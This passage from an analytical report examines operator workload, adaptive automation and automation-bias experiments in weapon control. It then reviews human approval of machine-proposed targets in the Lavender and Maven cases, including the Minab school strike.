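A few minutes can be most or all of the time an operator has to decide whether to fire. Flight 655 was in the air for seven minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, by the British estimate. Completing the mission is also a coarse test, because a commander could complete it after missing something that would have led to a death in a real attack.

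The 3.2% may also be too low, because steering a swarm through a headset is mostly visual work, the one component the sensors did not measure. Equal weighting adds to the problem, since little radio traffic and hand movement can offset visual overload.

The results came from two commanders who had helped build the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Adams and colleagues explain that cost, safety and the unfinished technology made it impractical to use outsiders. The exercise therefore shows what an expert can do, and an infantry soldier with only a short course might do much worse. People on the ground also helped by changing batteries and walking among the drones to "revive" them.

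### Help that comes only when needed

Instead of limiting the number of vehicles, designers can use adaptive automation, in which software takes over some of the work when the operator is struggling. They must then choose whether the operator or the software decides when this help begins. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, point out that making this decision adds to the operator's already heavy load, but letting the software make it takes authority away from the operator. They describe a compromise in which the software decides alone only in special circumstances, such as extreme time pressure.

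Software can give the operator more help when a planned event occurs, such as several drones beginning their attack runs. Cummings and colleagues objected that such triggers fail when something unexpected happens and don't account for differences between people. A trigger based on bodily signals responds to the individual operator, but the readings are noisy and vary greatly from one person to the next. Cummings and colleagues thought the technology of the time was not ready for operations.

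Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested a system that helped people when their bodily signals indicated high workload. The participants were selecting targets using several simulated combat drones, and a neural network learned to recognise high workload from their signals. They performed significantly better with this help than with none, and better than when help came at random times. The comparison with random timing matters because almost any help makes a hard task easier. Triggering help at each person's own limit worked better than using a group average.

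Wilson and Russell's result is good evidence that the timing of help matters. But a trigger based on the number of targets waiting might have worked as well, so the result doesn't show that the operator needs to wear sensors.

Newer studies support the general idea. Adams and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which people supervised a simulated aircraft while software decided how much to automate, using the same kind of workload estimates as in OFFSET. Overall performance improved. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a system that used eye movements and the time left before each drone reached a hazard to predict when the operator would fail to protect a drone. The system then alerted the operator to that threat, which halved the rate of damage compared with no alerts.

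The eye-movement model predicted failures, which a warning system for a weapon crew would also have to do, and the alerts left the decision with the operator. But flying into a hazard is much easier to define in advance than attacking the wrong vehicle. Comparing the alerts with no alerts also does not show how much of the benefit came from their timing.

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020), Planke, Lim and colleagues recorded brain activity and gaze from five aerospace students directing several drones in a simulated search for wildfires. The combined signals correlated at 0.73 with an index of the students' task performance calculated from mission data. The researchers propose using such readings to adjust the automation but did not test whether the adjustments would help.

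For weapons, how the software helps an overloaded crew matters more than what prompts it to help. Suppose the crew over the valley falls behind, and the software responds by switching three munitions from asking permission to attacking unless the crew vetoes it. This reduces the crew's workload, but gives the weapons more freedom when the crew is least able to watch them. It would be safer for the software to make the munitions circle until the crew catches up, though this would use fuel and might lose the target. An air-defence crew facing incoming missiles could not delay its response in this way.

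### Explanations that add to the work

Explanations of what each vehicle is doing can also help an operator keep up. They may well prevent mistakes, but the operator has to read them, and a swarm can produce many at once.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes the design of a display for search-and-rescue drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, the display showed the reason in a box, for example that the drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower to see better. Twenty-six students from a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions and wrote down what they thought was happening. When several events occurred together, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all.

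The students did not see a version without explanations, so part of the difficulty may have come from the events themselves. They were also watching recordings and had nothing else to do. An operator who had to give orders at the same time would probably have checked even less.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned the display to put the relevant video frames inside the box, so the operator could check a claim without searching the screen. They also showed the full explanation only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level. For other decisions, a coloured border indicated that the drone was acting on its own.

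Showing the evidence next to the claim is a clear improvement, but hiding explanations when the software's confidence is high is riskier. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. If its software had been highly confident in that mistake, the new display would have shown a coloured border and no explanation. On a weapon, high-confidence errors most need a person's attention, so this kind of filter would help only if confidence reliably fell when the software was wrong.

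### Less awareness, and no real deaths

Automation that lets one person command more vehicles also tends to reduce what that person knows about each one. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about what the team was doing as it became more autonomous. A supervisor who has lost track of what the vehicles are doing is slow to resume control, as Patriot crews were.

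Too little work also causes problems. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied people who supervised networked vehicles with very little to do for long periods. They became bored and distracted, but kept themselves busier than the task required. The 70% rule sets only an upper limit on workload, and a planner who assigned each operator one munition that rarely needed attention could not assume that the operator would be watching it.

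The participants in these experiments could not kill anyone. Cummings and Mitchell paid theirs $10 an hour and offered $50 for the best performance. The OFFSET robots disabled printed tags. As with air-defence simulators, it is hard to tell how people would behave if the targets were real.

They would probably take longer. If fear of killing a civilian made the operator over the valley spend 30 seconds on each munition instead of 15, the fan-out would fall from five to three, and under the 70% ceiling the operator could handle only two. After weeks of attacks that seemed to go well, an operator might instead check less than a volunteer does in a half-hour session. Each interaction would then be shorter, so the formula would give a higher capacity.

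## Experiments on accepting or rejecting a machine's target advice

Experiments only partly support the idea that overload makes operators follow a machine's wrong advice more often. The idea is plausible because checking advice takes attention. People with several tasks overlook more of an automated system's failures, and time pressure makes people rely somewhat more on advice. But extra mental effort can also make people less willing to take advice, and the main experiments on military targets did not isolate the effect of workload.

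### False alerts and missing alerts

Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission when it accepted the computer's label. An operator who let an attack over the valley continue because the screen showed no warning would be making an error of omission.

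Mental load probably matters more for errors of omission than for errors that follow a false alert. After a false alert, the operator knows what to check and when. To notice a missing alert, the operator has to keep checking things that look normal, and a busy person can easily stop doing this. Most experiments on target advice cannot test this, because participants receive advice about nearly every target.

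### Complacency and competing tasks

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the founding experiments on complacency, the habit of checking an automated system too rarely. Participants monitored an automated system for failures, either as their only task or while doing other tasks. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for the rest. Among people who had other tasks, those using the constant system were substantially worse at noticing failures after about 20 minutes. People whose only task was monitoring noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

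Trust alone therefore doesn't explain complacency. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and D. H. Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Suppose an operator can look at one thing every five seconds, and a failure stays visible for 20 seconds. An operator who watches only the machine will look at the failure about four times, while one who divides attention equally among four tasks will look at it once. If 20 quiet minutes lead the second operator to check the machine only once a minute, the chance of seeing the failure falls to one in three.

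Checking less is reasonable for someone who has seen no failures and has other work waiting. People have more reason to keep checking when a machine's reliability varies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that similarly found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

A more reliable machine can still be safer even if its operator misses a larger share of its failures. If better software cuts failures from 10% of cases to 2%, and the share the operator misses rises from 20% to 60%, uncaught failures still fall from 2% of cases to 1.2%. That is a 40% reduction, much smaller than the 80% reduction that tests of the software alone would show.

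### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put volunteers in charge of a simulated armed drone. To make the volunteers take the task seriously, the experimenters first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. On each of 12 trials, eight aerial pictures of buildings flashed for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

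| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First judgements that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, both groups kept their answers about 98% of the time, so they were not simply changing their minds at random.

The reversal rates cover both correct and wrong first judgements. The rate for correct ones can be estimated by assuming that the students' first judgements were as accurate before a disagreement as they were overall. In every 100 disagreements, the students made 58.3 reversals and their number of correct answers fell by 18.3, so about 38 reversals must have changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and 20 a wrong answer to a correct one. By this estimate, the students reversed 53% of their correct judgements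 and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the online adults gives 70% of correct judgements and 62% of wrong ones. But Holbrook and colleagues found that this group, too, was less likely to reverse a correct judgement, so the assumption probably fails there.

Whether this was overtrust depends on what participants could have known. Switching makes sense if the adviser is more accurate than you are. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so switching was reasonable given what they believed. They had no feedback that could have corrected the belief, although the robot's introduction had warned them that it could be wrong. Students who reversed a judgement had also been less sure of it, with an average confidence of 49%, compared with 66% for those who did not reverse theirs.

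The robot's appearance made little difference. A machine that only displayed its answer in a text box changed 65.1% of the online adults' judgements, and a talking humanoid changed 67.9%, so the finding may well apply to ordinary software. Participants were also less willing to abandon a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that wrong advice to attack may be less persuasive than wrong advice to hold back.

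These results do not show how often a trained crew would change its decision to follow a machine's advice. Remembering a symbol is unlike reading a radar track, and a crew would usually know something about its equipment's record. The experimenters also used pilot tests to make the task hard enough that people would feel unsure, so the reversal rates partly reflect the difficulty they chose. They did not vary workload, and they call for tests with military, police and emergency staff.

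### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

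In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants switched 23% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. They estimated that people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with moderate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. On this view, complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to doubt it.

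The curve is statistically significant, but the effect is small. Even with task difficulty, practice scores, age and education included, the models behind it predicted switching only slightly better than the average switching rate alone would (a pseudo-R² of about 0.01, where 0 means no better). There were also few people at the expert end, with only 25 participants answering both AI knowledge questions correctly.

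Switching is also not necessarily an error. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little accuracy by taking even random advice. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right, so skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI.

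A better measure is whether switching improved the answer. Among people with low practice scores, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This supports the idea that experience with AI improves judgement about its advice. But knowing how AI works does not help people see whether a wing is tapered, so participants with more AI background may have just looked more carefully.

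Each step up in difficulty raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. The harder rounds gave participants less time and also made the aircraft harder to see, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. It is also sensible to rely more on an adviser when you can see less.

### Military cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper's summary tables give switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched roughly 40% less often.

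The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The young civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more common. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, the "tested" adviser deserved no more trust than the other. Paying attention to test records helps a crew only if the records are accurate for the conditions the crew faces, and the Patriot crews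 of 2003 did not have such records.

Kahn and colleagues also counted the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They cite the Vincennes as a historical example, saying that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry doesn't support this account. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

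In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice from a familiar partner. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a fictional war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

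The dilemma has no correct answer, so this experiment can't show anyone following wrong advice. No group answered again without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds just because someone asked them to reconsider. But a robot had about the same influence as a person, and the West Point cadets switched about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a readiness to accept advice from anyone. If so, adding a human adviser to a crew would not protect it from bad advice unless that person had checked the evidence independently.

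### Time pressure and mental effort

The clearest test of time pressure comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, measured how far an AI's advice moved people's own estimates. Across 28 participants, average reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a significant but modest increase of about an eighth. People with more clinical experience relied on the AI less. Greater reliance is harmful only when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement, so the increase does not necessarily mean more errors.

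People need time both before and after they see advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on an AI when they had little time to study the case first, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to adjust far enough away from a wrong prediction.

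By contrast, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a paper on financial advice, cites evidence that people take less advice when processing it takes more mental effort. *From 911 to Hospital* adds that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions.

These findings are compatible if it matters whether the effort comes from judging the case or from reading the advice. Accepting a one-word answer such as "hostile" saves effort when the case is hard, and ignoring a page of reasons saves effort when the case is simple. This reading is plausible, but the studies did not test it directly, and their participants came from different professions.

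People who get too many alerts can also learn to ignore a machine. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a report that computer-security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them and consider 83% false. Someone in that position will reasonably dismiss a familiar type of alert, and will then dismiss the rare genuine one too. Overload can therefore lead people to accept bad advice or to reject good advice, and a commander who knows only that a crew is overloaded cannot tell which to expect.

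### First judgements, displayed uncertainty and forced delay

One remedy is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants did this in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Horowitz and Kahn, and many still switched, so it is not enough by itself. Neither team tested the reverse order, which might have been worse. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes a comparison under time pressure in which people who saw the advice first answered faster and about as accurately. Recording a judgement first may therefore delay a crew with seconds to decide, for little benefit. The crew over the valley would usually have time for it, and their commander could use a log of first judgements to see how often the software changes people's minds.

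Designers can also show how uncertain the machine is. Describing the adviser's testing was a crude way of doing this, and it influenced the cadets but hardly affected the young civilians. In the full survey, the description mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

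Software could instead withhold advice when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* proposes that this spares people some of the effort of judging whether to trust the advice, and that the benefit depends on how expert they feel. With weapons, withholding advice could cause errors of omission, because a busy crew might assume nothing is wrong when they see no warning. Displaying a label such as "cannot identify" would be safer than displaying nothing.

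A forced delay is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Another is showing advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such features reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such features in AI-assisted writing and found no significant difference in the mental load they imposed, though all of them may impose some.

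A 15-second delay would have used a quarter of the time that, by the British estimate, the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado. The delay also has to apply to the right action. If a weapon waits for approval, locking the "approve" button for a few seconds gives the operator time to think. If it attacks unless someone objects, the designer has to delay the attack and let the operator veto it at any point during the delay.

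### Sending the operator fewer cases

Software can limit how many cases it sends to a person instead of changing how advice appears. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) worked out how to choose those cases. The software examines a batch of contacts and estimates the probability *p* that each is hostile. It then classifies some itself and refers the rest to an operator, who judges them without seeing its estimates.

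The method needs a cost for each mistake. Kaza and colleagues' experiment used 8 for calling a harmless contact hostile and 12 for missing a hostile one. If the software decides, it picks the cheaper option, so its expected cost is the smaller of 8(1 − *p*) and 12*p*. If the operator decides while handling *w* contacts, the expected cost is

8(1 − *p*)*F*(*w*) + 12*p*[1 − *H*(*w*)]

Here *H*(*w*) is the share of hostile contacts the operator recognises at load *w*, and *F*(*w*) is the share of harmless ones the operator calls hostile. A contact's referral index is the software's cost minus the operator's, which is the expected saving from referring that contact. For each possible load *w*, the software adds up the *w* highest indices, then chooses the load with the largest total. The full method can also subtract a fixed cost for each referral, but the experiment set this cost to zero.

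To measure *H* and *F*, Kaza and colleagues had volunteers classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts on a simulated radar screen in two minutes. The volunteers clicked on each contact to see its speed, altitude and other details, and followed a decision tree. Followed correctly, the tree recognised 87% of hostile contacts and mislabelled 4.6% of harmless ones. The results roughly matched a simple model in which each contact takes 12 seconds, so that people finish ten and the computer assigns the rest at random. Under that model, someone with 15 contacts has an *H* of about 75% and an *F* of about 20%. The expected costs per contact are then:

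| Probability that the contact is hostile | Software decides | Operator with 10 contacts | Operator with 15 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

If a batch has ten contacts at 40% and five at 70%, referring only the ten reduces expected loss by about 40 units. Referring all 15 reduces it by only about 25, because the extra five leave the operator less time for the most doubtful ones. The software should keep any contact at 95% in either case.

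In a second experiment, 14 people each worked through 12 batches of 30 contacts under two policies. One policy selected how many contacts to refer and which ones, and the other always referred seven at random. The first policy produced significantly lower costs (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). In separate computer simulations, the reduction was at least 15%.

The experiment supports referring the right cases more strongly than it supports lightening the load. Kaza and colleagues had already used measurements of human performance to set the random policy's load at seven contacts. In the simulations, a policy that selected cases carefully but kept the load constant did almost as well as the full method. Kaza and colleagues also excluded 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment for completing less than 55% of the contacts, and the load may have affected those people most.

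Because the operator doesn't see the software's answer, they can't follow it too readily. But the software alone classifies every contact it doesn't pass to the operator, including those it rates most likely to be hostile. If a "hostile" label led straight to an attack, no person would review those contacts or have a chance to catch a high-confidence error. A force could require a person to approve every attack, but that would restore much of the work the method saves.

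Conklin and colleagues propose something similar for submarine crews who monitor their vessel's computer network. Software would estimate the crew's load from data the submarine already records, such as more than 15 nearby contacts or three manoeuvres within an hour, and hold back low-value alerts when the load was high. They have not yet tested whether those signs predict worse decisions, and they warn that handling more alerts automatically could teach operators to approve whatever remains. They would therefore keep every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly send the operator a sample to review, so the crew keeps seeing cases where the software might be wrong.

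## Approving machine-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military used Lavender in Gaza, and the US military used the Maven Smart System in Iran. Both are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. They proposed targets, and people approved the attacks. They are relevant to autonomous weapons because they could propose targets faster than people had previously checked them, so the software set the pace of the decisions.

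A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target has less time than the Patriot crew had, by the British estimate, to judge the Tornado. The reviewer then faces the next target immediately. Most of what the public knows about these reviews comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists, and no public study has measured the reviewers' workload.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described a system that marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. In the first weeks of the war, according to +972, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

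The officers said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% belonged to the groups. It then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists without having to find out why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was male.

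That check could catch only women listed by mistake, since the armed wings had no women. A man whom the software had confused with a militant of the same name would pass. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. If one in ten of those were women, the check would remove about 370 people and leave about 3,330 who were wrongly listed.

Marking the wrong person could lead to the deaths of a whole family. According to The Conversation, +972 reported that a companion system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person came home. The officers also said the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. Under such a rule, a reviewer who correctly confirmed a target could still be approving the deaths of many other people.

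In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

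The two accounts may be compatible on procedure, because the statement describes what analysts were required to do and the officers described what they did. They conflict on what the software was for. The Guardian later reported on a 2023 lecture in which a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find Hamas members in 2021. The lecture supports the officers' account that such tools existed, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking their output.

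The 20-second and 10% figures still rest mainly on the six officers' accounts. The Guardian's coverage of Lavender adds little independent support because +972 had shared those accounts with it (Fortune, 2024).

If the officers' account is right, command policy explains more than overload does. Reviewing 37,000 names for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about 15 days for 100 people working 12-hour shifts. Half an hour may well be too short to establish whether someone is a militant, but the army had time for far more than 20 seconds per name. The officers were also following orders when they relied on the machine, whereas participants in the experiments on automation bias chose for themselves whether to accept advice.

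### Maven between intelligence and strike

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, covers much more of the path to an attack than Lavender. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an article by the Arms Control Association, draws on a March 2026 talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Together with other accounts, it suggests roughly this sequence:

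1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. Software marks points of interest in the data for intelligence officers.
3. For a given target, Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it.
4. It drafts courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
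5. It helps staff pass the proposed strike up the chain of command for approval.

The fifth step comes from a 2024 Pentagon release cited in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The person giving approval at that step depends on everything done before it. A well-drafted plan with the right aircraft and bomb can look convincing even if the description of the target is wrong.

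The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Arms Control Association counts 13,000 targets in 38 days. The commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes.

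"Supported" could mean that the software found a target nobody knew about, or only that staff used it to assign an aircraft to a known one. Chatham House noted in March that the exact use of Maven in Iran was unclear. Reports also conflict about the role of Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic that works alongside Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

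*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the first uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Supporters of such systems expect better information to spare civilians, and in principle it could, but civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced. The timing alone does not prove that the software caused the rise.

### How long a thousand reviews take

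At 20 seconds each, 1,000 targets take 20,000 seconds to review, or under six hours. One person could finish in a shift. At 30 minutes each they take 500 hours, which would occupy about 21 people working round the clock. Since people sleep, the number needed is larger:

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | People needed to finish in a day, on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
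| 5 minutes | 83 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |

Forty-two trained reviewers is a small number for the US military, so a pace of 1,000 targets a day does not by itself require anyone to review a target in seconds. Staff also had more than a day. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), found that the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February. If that left three days, 14 people working 12-hour shifts could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets. The armed forces could have checked naval bases and other fixed sites months earlier.

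The average pace was lower after the first day. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 171 hours a day, enough work for 15 people.

Adding reviewers does not help if one commander has to approve every target. A commander who stayed awake for 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, and could only judge whether the staff seemed to have done their work. Some targets also move, and a missile launcher may drive off before a half-hour review ends. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators had exceedingly little time to review the intelligence, and that this would lead to mistakes.

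Erfan's summary suggests that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet a list of proposed targets from hours of staff work to minutes. Some of that saving was probably harmless, because copying coordinates between systems by hand does not help prevent mistaken attacks. The summary does not separate the time saved on clerical work from the time lost for judgement, and only the lost time for judgement would make a mistaken attack more likely.

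### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at about 11:20 local time, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A teacher who survived recalled that the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, an Iranian prosecutor put the death toll at 156, lower than the 168 in earlier reports.

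The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite pictures, which found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Just Security reports that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was known to operate in the war. Video also showed a Tomahawk hitting the base that day.

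A preliminary American inquiry found within two weeks that US forces were probably responsible. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Montana Sports, that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the building was on an approved target list. The missile therefore probably hit the place its operators had targeted, but their information about that place was wrong.

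A July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) cites press reports that in 2019 an analyst recorded that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst entered this in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but the database still did not change.

### Why careful reviewers miss stale data

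Someone reviewing a database entry labelled "naval facility" can confirm that the coordinates match the building, that the weapon suits it and that the right officer has signed, even if the label is ten years out of date and the building is now a school. Examining the entry more closely would not reveal the error, because the evidence is elsewhere.

Suppose 20 entries on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewer's screen shows a clue to only ten of the errors, such as a recent photograph that contradicts the label. A reviewer with 20 seconds per entry might notice two of the clues, leaving 18 errors, and one with half an hour might notice nine, leaving 11. Even a very careful reviewer could not reduce the errors below ten without consulting information that isn't on the screen.

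A second reviewer who reads the same entry would rely on the same old label, so agreement between the two reviewers would be weak evidence that the label is correct. Agreement between the Patriot batteries in 2003 was similarly weak evidence.

Information from outside the database could have exposed the mistake at Minab. According to Erfan's summary, a 2018 satellite picture already showed a football pitch, painted walls and playground markings. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reports that the school also had its own website. A reviewer looking for such evidence could probably have found it within half an hour. But nothing in the label made this entry more suspicious than the other 999, so the reviewer would have had to search outside the database for every target.

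Reviewers can use the age of an entry to decide where to look first. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. They said that senior officials had repeatedly bypassed the alerts for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

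If those sources are right, the reviewers could not see that the building was a school, though commanders could see that nobody had checked it recently. Connecting the two databases would have fixed the first problem. Fixing the second required someone willing to delay a strike or leave a target off the first day's list.

Commanders may have had many such alerts. If 300 of 1,000 targets carried one and each check took two hours, the checks would take 600 hours, or a 12-hour day for 50 people. Someone under orders to begin the assault on time might well decide that most of the 300 were fine. They would probably be right, which makes it easy to get into the habit of bypassing alerts. A planner could still have put the 300 at the back of the queue, since a base that has stood for a decade would usually still be there the next day. The exception would be a base whose ships or weapons might leave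 once the war began.

### What is known about Maven's part

The military's use of Maven throughout the campaign is well established, but the evidence that Maven contributed to the Minab strike is weaker. The public record does not show whether the software proposed the school, displayed an existing entry from the target list or only helped to assign the missile.

In March, officials told the New York Times that they considered the error a common human one, unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources and called the initial rush to blame AI mistaken.

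The Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to the software. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the unreleased review listed causes including over-reliance on AI, old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline's claim that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than the findings in the article.

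The March and September accounts differ less than they seem to, because expecting software to do a check that it does not do is a human error that involves AI. If staff assumed the data were sound because Maven raised no flag, they made an error of omission.

This is harder to reconcile with CNN's report, because one group of sources describes missing flags and the other describes alerts that people bypassed. The target-development platform may not be the same software as Maven. The alerts may also have concerned only the age of an entry, while staff expected Maven to flag that the entry contradicted recent pictures. It is also possible that different people saw different screens. The full inquiry could settle this, but the Pentagon has not released it.

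### The inquiry and the new software checks

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after the preliminary finding, and expected investigators to interview planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a July CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to a need to examine failures going back years.

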